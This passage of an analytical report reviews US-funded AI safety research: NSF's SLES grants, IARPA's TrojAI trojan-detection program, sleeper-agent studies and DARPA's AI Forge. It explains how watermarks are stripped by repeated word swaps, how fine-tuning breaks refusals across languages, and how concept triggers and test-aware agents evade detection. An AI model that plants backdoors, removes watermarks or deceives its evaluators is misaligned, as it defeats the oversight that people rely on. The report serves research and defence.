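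To get such answers, the software has to track uncertainty through a neural network and then through the car it controls. The team plans to check its results on small real vehicles and in a simulator. The accuracy of the probabilities depends on the assumed range of conditions, though, so the 12.5 percent is wrong if worn brakes can stretch the stopping distance to 15 meters.

The second Penn award, which Mallon places in the Synergy category, combines reinforcement learning with conformal prediction, a statistical method that needs fewer assumptions. Suppose a robot estimates its distance from people, and the researchers measure its error in 99 test scenes. For a 5 percent risk they sort the errors and take number

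(99 + 1) × (1 − 0.05) = 95

from the smallest. If that error is 40 centimeters, the robot can treat every person as 40 centimeters closer than they appear. In at least 95 percent of new scenes, on average, the error will be no larger than this margin. The researchers don't need to understand the robot's vision network, and the errors may follow any pattern. As with the delivery robot's simulated trips, though, the guarantee holds only if the new scenes resemble the test scenes.

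Michigan, Arizona State and Ohio State are working on a different weakness of reinforcement learning, its usual focus on average reward. One driving policy might earn 10 points on every trip, while another earns 11 points on 99 trips and loses 89 on the hundredth, when it crashes. Both average 10 points per trip. Distributional reinforcement learning estimates how likely each outcome is, which makes it possible to distinguish the two policies and reject the one that crashes.

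### Testing whether a system has the right goal

These methods assume that the designers know what they want the system to do. Brown's Utah project studies what happens when the system has to work out its goal from people, so it comes closest to NSF's concern about systems "competently achieving unintended objectives". In *High-Confidence Guarantees for Safe Reward and Policy Learning Under Uncertainty* (2025), he sets three goals: limits on how badly a system might perform when it learns from human feedback, "unit tests" for alignment (in software, these check small pieces of a program one at a time), and behavior that remains acceptable when the system is unsure what people want.

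Some of this research is about how a robot can tell when it has seen enough demonstrations. For example, a person showing a robot how to carry cups may always walk around the rug, either to protect it or because that path is shorter. The robot can assign a probability to each goal that would explain the demonstrations. It can reasonably stop asking for more once its planned behavior would do nearly as well as the best possible behavior under goals that together have a 95 percent probability.

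The remaining 5 percent matters if it includes a goal under which the plan would be disastrous. The calculation also doesn't work if the person's real goal isn't on the list. Brown cites a paper on this question that was a best-paper finalist at a 2024 conference on human-robot interaction, and a 2021 paper on verifying that a system's values match a person's. The 2021 paper predates the grant, and the other probably does too, so they are better evidence of the expertise NSF chose to fund than of the grant's results.

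### A negative result on generated text

Harvard's project deals with generative AI systems such as ChatGPT and, according to the National Science Foundation, aims to develop methods for deploying them with theoretical assurance that they will behave as intended. Hanlin Zhang of Harvard, by contrast, presented a result about what cannot be assured, "The Impossibility of Strong Watermarking".

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets a detector recognize a model's output. One common design secretly divides the vocabulary into two halves and makes the model favor words from one half. In 200 words of ordinary text, about 100 would be favored words, with a standard deviation of about 7. If the model produces 160, the excess is

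(160 − 100) / 7.07 ≈ 8.5

standard deviations, which is far too large to be chance. The desired safety property is that nobody can remove this pattern without making the text noticeably worse. A watermark with that property is called strong.

Put informally, this is hard to achieve because an attacker needs only a way to make small changes and a way to judge whether the text is still good. They replace a few words, keep the change if the text still reads well, and repeat, without needing to know which words the model favors. After they have replaced 150 of the 200 words without regard to the secret list, the expected number of favored words falls to 115, with 40 among the remaining original words and 75 among the new ones. The excess is then about 2.1 standard deviations, too small to detect reliably.

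The argument applies only when a text can be written in many acceptable ways. A question with only one correct answer leaves no room for either a watermark or an attacker's changes. A weaker watermark can still identify text from people who don't try to remove it. The negative result is a reason not to depend on watermarks against a determined opponent.

In the other first-round project on generative models, researchers at UCLA and Illinois are looking for ways to verify and enforce limits on what a model generates. Cho-Jui Hsieh's workshop talk described formal and empirical tests of robustness. The task is difficult because each generated word changes the input for the next, so a small change early on can alter everything that follows.

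Zhang's subject also fits oddly with a program that excluded securing systems against adversaries, since someone who removes a watermark is an adversary. One workshop poster went further and dealt with manipulating robots controlled by language models, though the poster session included researchers from outside the program. Still, grantees who studied generative AI evidently found it hard to separate accidental failures from deliberate ones.

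### Finding safety in a model's weights

Zhao's Illinois project comes closest to examining internals. In Zhao (2025), *Efficient Model Editing for Safe Information Localization and Stitching*, he thanks SLES for its support and asks where in a model's weights a particular ability is stored. The method starts with two copies of a model, one before and one after fine-tuning (further training for a task). Subtracting the old weights from the new gives a "task vector",

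*τ* = *θ*_new − *θ*_old,

a list of how much each weight changed. The researchers then look for a mask *γ*, with a 1 for each change to keep and a 0 for each to discard, that gives the lowest error on the task when they use *θ*_old + *γ* · *τ* as the model. They want a sparse mask, one with few 1s.

They developed this partly to combine several abilities in one model. Suppose a model has only three weights. Training it to rate reviews changes them by (0.40, 0.01, −0.02), and training it to spot paraphrases changes them by (0.01, −0.03, 0.60). Averaging the two gives (0.205, −0.01, 0.29), which roughly halves the large change that each task probably depends on. If the masks keep only the first weight's change for reviews and the third's for paraphrases, the combined change is (0.40, 0, 0.60), which preserves both large changes in full.

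Zhao tested RoBERTa-base, a fairly small language model, on 12 language tasks, using masks that kept about 1 to 10 percent of the weights. The masks selected the highest percentage of weights in layer normalization, the parts of the network that rescale signals between steps. Those parts are small, so they may still contain only a modest share of all the selected weights.

A mask shows where a change matters but not what the weights compute. RoBERTa-base has about 125 million weights, so even a mask covering 1 percent of them includes more than a million, too many for a person to read. That may be why Zhao put a question mark after "more transparent and explainable" beside mechanistic interpretability on his slide.

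The team has also looked for a mathematical explanation of why one can combine models at all. Its theorem limits how much error a combined model can add on task *i*:

added error ≤ 2 · *L* · *C* · (1 + *ε*).

Here *L* describes how sharply the error can curve as the weights change, *C* limits the size of the task vectors, and *ε* is small when the vectors for different tasks are nearly perpendicular. If *L* is 1, *C* is 0.01 and *ε* is 0.1, the added error can't exceed 0.022. This guarantee is about performance on the tasks, so it covers safety only if someone has defined a task whose error measures safety.

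The experiments more relevant to this program concern models that refuse harmful requests in several languages. Fine-tuning such a model on harmful examples in one language also breaks its refusals in others. Zhao explains this by showing that the weights the method selects for different languages overlap. He also describes a direct test in which copying the selected weights from a compromised model into a normal one made it unsafe, even in languages the attack had not used. This is better evidence than the overlap alone because it shows that changing the weights changes the behavior.

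A buyer with a suspect model could not use the method as it stands, because it requires examples of the behavior to search for and a copy of the model from before the change. TrojAI did not give its performers a clean reference of that kind. The method could help a developer who has kept the earlier version and suspects that fine-tuning has damaged the model's safety. The work on combining models appeared in a journal in 2024, and NSF made the award in September of that year, so the grant probably did not pay for all of it.

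### Why the results are hard to judge

Many of the grants are still running. The Cornell–Georgia Tech award runs from October 2024 to September 2027, according to CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*. Malikopoulos and Vamvoudakis planned to test their methods in a model city with robotic cars and in a virtual-reality driving simulator. New Hampshire's grant started on August 30, 2024, and could continue until 2028 because Synergy grants may last four years. First-round Foundation grants were limited to three years and should be ending about now, unless NSF has extended them.

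Even finished projects will be hard to compare. Tong and He (2025) define safety in *NetSafe* as maintaining performance despite disturbances and changes in the data. Matni's team promises a process that becomes safer with each cycle, and the Nebraska–Augusta team wants to prove statements about a particular vehicle. The workshop's participants recognized this difficulty and proposed competitions or benchmarks with a variety of safety problems, so that researchers from different fields could share ideas.

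*Science of Safe AI*, which its organizers wrote as a research agenda, is the closest thing to a public account of the program as a whole. It says that testing gives no formal guarantee, while formal verification does but scales poorly and often can't handle properties that depend on meaning. Monitoring a deployed system is difficult because the correct answer may be unknown at the time. The group on design added that much robustness research uses artificial threats, such as tiny changes to pixels, rather than real ones, such as rain and fog. NSF had asked applicants to work on these problems, and the participants still considered them open in February 2025.

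### Changes to the grants and the end of the call

At least one grant seems to have moved to another university. FindGrants lists the Nebraska–Augusta abstract under award number 2612141, for up to $400,000 and ending on July 31, 2027. NSF award numbers normally begin with the last two digits of the fiscal year, so a project from the 2023 list should not have a number starting with 26. The most likely explanation is that an investigator took the grant to another university, since NSF usually issues a new award in that case. But FindGrants doesn't name the recipient, and as a secondary source it may contain errors.

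Lars Lindemann, who attended the workshop as a researcher at the University of Southern California, has also moved. GRASP Lab now lists him at ETH Zürich in Switzerland. SLES was open only to US institutions, so presumably either someone in the United States would have to take over his part of the project or the university would have to end it early. There is no public sign of which happened.

No termination is listed on any project page or grant listing for these awards, and Arizona State lists its project as active. This is weak evidence that none of the grants were terminated in 2025 or 2026, since universities don't always update such pages.

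The National Science Foundation archived the call after its two deadlines and has not renewed the program. Archiving stops new applications but doesn't cancel existing grants. In their 2025 report, the workshop's organizers called 2023 and 2024 the "first two iterations" of the call, as if they expected more. They argued that safety is a good subject for government-funded research because companies give it a lower priority, since it is hard to make money from.

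## 2024–2026: who used the results and what followed

TrojAI's research teams finished in December 2024, and IARPA's final report followed 13 months later. By then, the program's leaders had made several claims about its success and influence, some of which can be compared with the program's own scores and publication list.

### The program's verdict on itself

Reese and colleagues write that TrojAI was "successful in achieving its core objectives" and helped turn trojans from an academic curiosity into a recognized national security concern. In the same report, they call language models a "security crisis" and say that completely removing a trojan is an unsolved problem. Whether these assessments are consistent depends on what TrojAI's objectives were.

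In their introduction, they name two tasks, detection and later removal. By this standard, TrojAI did fairly well at detection and made a start on removal. IARPA set a higher standard on its program page, where it promised detectors that were quick, accurate, robust and "easily integrable".

The detectors met parts of that standard in some rounds. Weight analysis was fast, but detectors for language models took so long that the Software Engineering Institute ran only each team's best entry when it tested them on weaker trojans. Accuracy was often excellent until the language-model round of October 2024. The detectors were weakest on robustness. Reese and colleagues write that they easily overfitted to the characteristics of a round, and that teams needed "significant work" to move a technique from one domain to another. Such software would be hard for a buyer to integrate, because each new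 kind of model would require more example models and more tuning.

A buyer usually has one suspect model and few others like it. Late in the program, the teams began to work on detection with little data. One of the most successful methods trains several "student" models to imitate the suspect model, then checks statistically whether they differ from it as students of a trojaned model tend to. Reese and colleagues report that most teams adapted their detectors to work with fewer examples or none, but still list this kind of detection as under-explored.

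Nearly all of the report's roughly 70 authors had a stake in its conclusions. Two were at IARPA, and the rest were divided about equally between the evaluators and the performers. This is normal for a final report, and the report discusses several failures frankly. The scores deserve more trust than the overall verdict because NIST computed them on hidden models and the performers could not choose which results appeared on the leaderboard.

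Outside commentary does little to test the verdict. Sawers (2026), in *Trojan force*, an article for the defense news site Resilience Media, summarizes the findings without testing them. He does note that the report deals with hypothetical risks, although the report describes the danger under the heading "The Threat is Real and Strategic". TrojAI's contests showed that trojans are feasible, but the evaluators had planted those trojans themselves. For evidence from outside the laboratory, the report's references include a 2023 case in which a security company uploaded a doctored language model to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and a 2024 news story about some 100 models on the same site that could run malicious code. Both show that harmful models can reach the public. But the first was a demonstration, and the second was about malicious code in model files, an ordinary software attack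 that doesn't require a trigger trained into the model.

### How far the "security crisis" goes beyond the tests

In February 2024, Reese said on IARPA's website that his partners were "making great strides in proving that this is not an unsolvable problem". But in January 2026, he and his coauthors wrote that language models made traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible".

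The October 2024 round, where detectors did little better than chance, is good evidence for the later view. But the contests did not include some of the attacks the authors now worry about most, such as triggers that consist of an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. Both language-model detection rounds used exact words or phrases. If the trigger were instead the subject of ship repair, a model could give bad advice in any conversation about ships' engines or hulls, whatever words the user chose, and a detector would have no single phrase to reconstruct. Four members of the Software Engineering Institute's evaluation team described a way of planting concept triggers in a 2025 paper, so the attack is feasible. The contest scores don't show how well TrojAI's detectors would handle it.

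The contests also left out language models with more than seven billion parameters, models trained to reason at length, models for speech and other audio, and agents that act on their own, all of which Reese and colleagues list as gaps. Their word "crisis" therefore describes partly what they measured and partly what they expect from such systems. The extrapolation is reasonable, since their detectors tended to do worse as models grew.

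Their judgment on removal is better supported, because even the best language-model repairs in the contest left most triggers working. Reese had sounded more hopeful in SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*, an interview from shortly after the research teams finished. He described knowledge distillation, in which developers train a smaller model to imitate a larger one, as "a pretty reliable mitigation to remove some of the triggers". Distillation is meant to work because the smaller model learns only from the larger one's answers to the inputs it is shown. If none of those inputs contains the trigger, the smaller model has little opportunity to learn the response to it. The two statements are compatible because Reese claimed only that distillation removes *some* triggers, but a buyer who doesn't know a model's trigger can't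 test whether distillation removed it.

### What "massive scientific impact" meant

In the same interview, Reese said that TrojAI had had "a massive scientific impact." As evidence, he said that its performers and evaluators had produced a little over 150 publications.

An appendix to the final report lists 127, of which three were still unpublished. The difference doesn't show that Reese exaggerated. The authors warn that the list is incomplete and may omit doctoral dissertations, for example, and it does leave out the evaluators' paper on concept triggers. The 124 published items divide by year as follows:

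| Year | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Publications listed** | 5 | 20 | 24 | 35 | 35 | 5 |

About 70 of the 127 titles mention trojans, backdoors or poisoning. Many of the others cover other machine learning topics, such as pruning language models, recovering variable names from compiled programs, or choosing how many classifiers to combine. Some of this work was probably useful for detection. For instance, several papers from the International Computer Science Institute's team study the statistical properties of weights, and the team's detector relied on such properties. Still, the total overstates how much TrojAI published on its central problem.

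At least 15 of the titles describe a new way to attack a model, although the 2019 call had excluded such work. The research therefore probably also gave attackers some new ideas, as published security research often does.

A publication count doesn't show whether anyone besides the funded researchers used the work. Citations by outsiders and outside use of the datasets would be better evidence. Reese also told SIGNAL Media that TrojAI's data "really seems to be a standard" for research on poisoning attacks. His example was a presentation at Black Hat, a security conference, by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. He said the institute had no part in TrojAI but used its data to develop a kind of firewall for reinforcement-learning agents.

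IARPA hoped for this kind of use when it decided to publish the datasets. But this is a single example, reported by the program's own manager, so it is weak evidence for calling the data a standard. Reese and colleagues are more modest in the final report, conceding that outside involvement fell short of their hopes.

In May 2025, NIST added the models left over from building the contests to the government's data catalog, as *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025). NIST warns that these models "should not be considered high quality" and tells users to check the information supplied with each one. A trojan that works only occasionally is a defect in a contest model, but it could help a researcher repeat the Software Engineering Institute's study of weak trojans.

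### Borrowing from other researchers

TrojAI also drew on outside research. Its researchers tested linear weight analysis on models from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, and Reese and colleagues cite a 2024 paper on lessons from a later challenge on language models. TrojAI's teams therefore followed the other contest and used its data, but this isn't evidence that the challenge's organizers took anything from TrojAI.

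The same is true of research at AI companies. In January 2024, Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, published work on "sleeper agents", language models trained to deceive in ways that later safety training failed to remove. In April 2024, it reported that it could detect the deception with simple probes of such a model's internal state. Reese and colleagues cite both results. The second resembles the Software Engineering Institute's finding with linear probes and appeared the same month TrojAI opened its first language-model round.

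TrojAI had a head start of several years in studying hidden behavior in image classifiers and small text models, but it started late on large language models. By then, companies were doing similar experiments on their own models. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that their work on sophisticated language-model backdoors was "only introductory".

### Hopes for a product

The last chapter of the final report begins with a section called "Commercial and Governmental Impact", which describes the harm that a trojan could do. For example, a trojan hidden in a system that controls energy production could cause power outages. The section doesn't name any organization that uses a TrojAI detector.

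In early 2025, Reese also described adoption as still to come. He hoped the research would lead to a commercial antivirus program for AI models, and he thought some teams might start companies but couldn't say whether they would. He also wanted some organization to become "a sort of 'Underwriters Lab' for AI models". Underwriters Laboratories tests products such as electrical appliances for safety, and manufacturers use its mark to reassure buyers. A similar laboratory for AI could examine companies' models before government agencies buy them.

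Such a laboratory would avoid some of the problems that a single buyer faces. It could train hundreds of reference models for each new kind of product and run trigger searches too slow for a small office. It could also send suspicious models to human experts, so a false alarm would delay a sale rather than end it. But the laboratory would still depend on vendors for access to the weights, and its certificates would be misleading if the detectors couldn't find newer kinds of trigger. After the results of October 2024, a certificate for a language model would have been weak evidence that the model had no trigger.

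The recommendations to organizations reflect this. They include setting up a team or certification body to test models before use in critical systems, but also checking where data and models come from, filtering inputs, and monitoring a model's behavior after deployment, because "no single safeguard is sufficient". Most of these measures don't require TrojAI software.

No user of the detectors has been named, but this is weak evidence that nobody used them. IARPA works for intelligence agencies, which might not reveal how they check their models. Reese said that organizations could start integrating some of the methods right away if necessary, so the software may have been ready for trials. The program has publicly shown some use of its data by outside researchers, but not that its customers use its software.

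### The AI Action Plan and AI Forge

In July 2025, while IARPA was winding TrojAI down, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which called for a new technology development program on related problems. DARPA would lead it, in collaboration with NSF and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The program was to advance interpretability, resistance to attack, and "AI control", meaning techniques that keep an AI system doing what people intend.

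DARPA and NSF responded to the Action Plan with AI Forge. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the program's guide for researchers, quotes the plan's instruction and gives the page number. It also describes conversations with the people who wrote the plan and a January 2026 workshop attended by eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies. The connection between plan and program is much clearer than for TrojAI or SLES, because the White House asked for AI Forge first and DARPA cites that request as a basis for its work.

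In its announcement of June 1, 2026, also titled *AI Forge* (2026), DARPA set out 15 research challenges and asked universities to describe what they could contribute by June 22. Several of the challenges are close to questions that TrojAI or SLES had worked on:

| What DARPA wants | Nearest earlier work |
|---|---|
| To establish which internal mechanisms cause a model's decision, so that operators can predict its behavior | The probes and autoencoders that TrojAI's evaluators tried |
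| To trace every component of an AI system from training to deployment, including parts made by other AI systems | TrojAI's concern with models from outside suppliers |
| To contain an agent on the assumption that it may not be trustworthy | TrojAI's filters for models that nobody can certify as clean |
| To build models that notice when they may be pursuing the wrong goal and ask for guidance | SLES research on unintended objectives |
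| To design evaluations that predict behavior in real use, even for agents that may recognize a test | TrojAI's small experiments on the "treacherous turn" |

These similarities don't show that AI Forge developed from the earlier programs. DARPA names the workshop, the Action Plan and its authors as sources for the challenges, and people who worry about the same systems tend to ask similar questions.

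The challenge on tracing components shows why the older problem is still relevant. DARPA suggests "diff testing", which compares the behavior of two versions of a model to find out what an update changed. If the update contains a trojan, however, both versions may give the same answers to every test that lacks the trigger. DARPA also suggests cryptographic signatures, which can prove that nobody altered a model after the developer signed it, but not that the developer's training data was clean. Tracing would narrow down where a trojan could have come from, but someone would still have to look for the trojan itself.

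AI Forge also covers both sabotage and accident, which the earlier programs treated separately. DARPA asks for models that withstand "deliberate attack from a thinking adversary" and for ways to prevent a model from learning the wrong goal by accident. Research on a suspicious behavior would therefore fit the program even if the researcher didn't know whether somebody had planted it.

### Whether AI Forge has started, and with what money

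By mid-2026, AI Forge had a guide, partners and considerable interest from universities. On its program page, *AI Forge*, DARPA reports nearly 130 responses to its June request. The next step was a forum of universities, companies and government agencies, which DARPA planned to launch in summer 2026. The forum, run by a nonprofit, would choose, fund and manage the research. The program page still describes the forum as something DARPA "will establish", and it lists no awards or total budget.

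Matthew Marge, who manages AI Forge at DARPA, gave an expected project size of $750,000 to $3 million "or higher" in a letter published on LessWrong as *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*. Each project would last up to a year. The largest SLES grants were $1.5 million for up to four years, or $375,000 a year, so even the smallest AI Forge project would spend money at least twice as fast. Marge wrote that a call for short proposals would follow, leading to a "Pitch Day".

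Short, well-funded projects suit a field in which models become outdated quickly. NSF and DARPA also plan to review the list of challenges every six months, whereas TrojAI's performers worked on much the same central problem from 2020 to 2024. But a year is short for a university team that has to hire students first, and some of the problems probably can't be solved in that time. TrojAI's evaluators needed several years just to build and understand their test models.

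The companies' role could make a larger difference. DARPA wants the forum to combine academic talent with the companies' most advanced models and computing power. That would address a serious weakness of TrojAI, whose teams could study only models small enough to download and run. But the companies would also help manage research on the flaws of their own products. The philanthropies behind SLES had no such role. Until the forum publishes its rules, it will be hard to tell how much the companies influence which questions researchers ask, or whether they can limit what researchers publish.

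### The other possible successors

Reese and colleagues write that "it feels that TrojAI is ending too soon", but that other DARPA and IARPA programs, which they don't name, were looking to continue the work. AI Forge could be one, since DARPA held the AI Forge workshop the same month the final report came out. Intelligence agencies took part in the workshop, though IARPA is not one of AI Forge's three partners.

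In April 2026, IARPA announced five new programs that would apply AI to intelligence work. *IARPA Unveils Five AI-Focused Research Programs to Advance Intelligence Capabilities* (Smith, 2026) describes tools for designing circuits, monitoring places by satellite, interpreting coded language, working out where someone filmed a video, and assessing neurological conditions from video. None of the descriptions includes checking a model for hidden behavior, although an agency that adopted the tools would have the same reasons to check them as it had in 2019.

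In February 2026, DARPA started another program on trustworthy AI, Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA). *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (Daigle, 2026) reports DARPA's view that developers now tend to add automated reasoning to a language model as an extra part, which gives only weak assurance. CLARA aims to integrate the two more tightly, so that logical proofs can support the system's conclusions. CLARA is closer to the verification research that SLES funded than to TrojAI, because it aims to build new systems that people can check, while TrojAI's detectors had to examine whatever model a supplier delivered.
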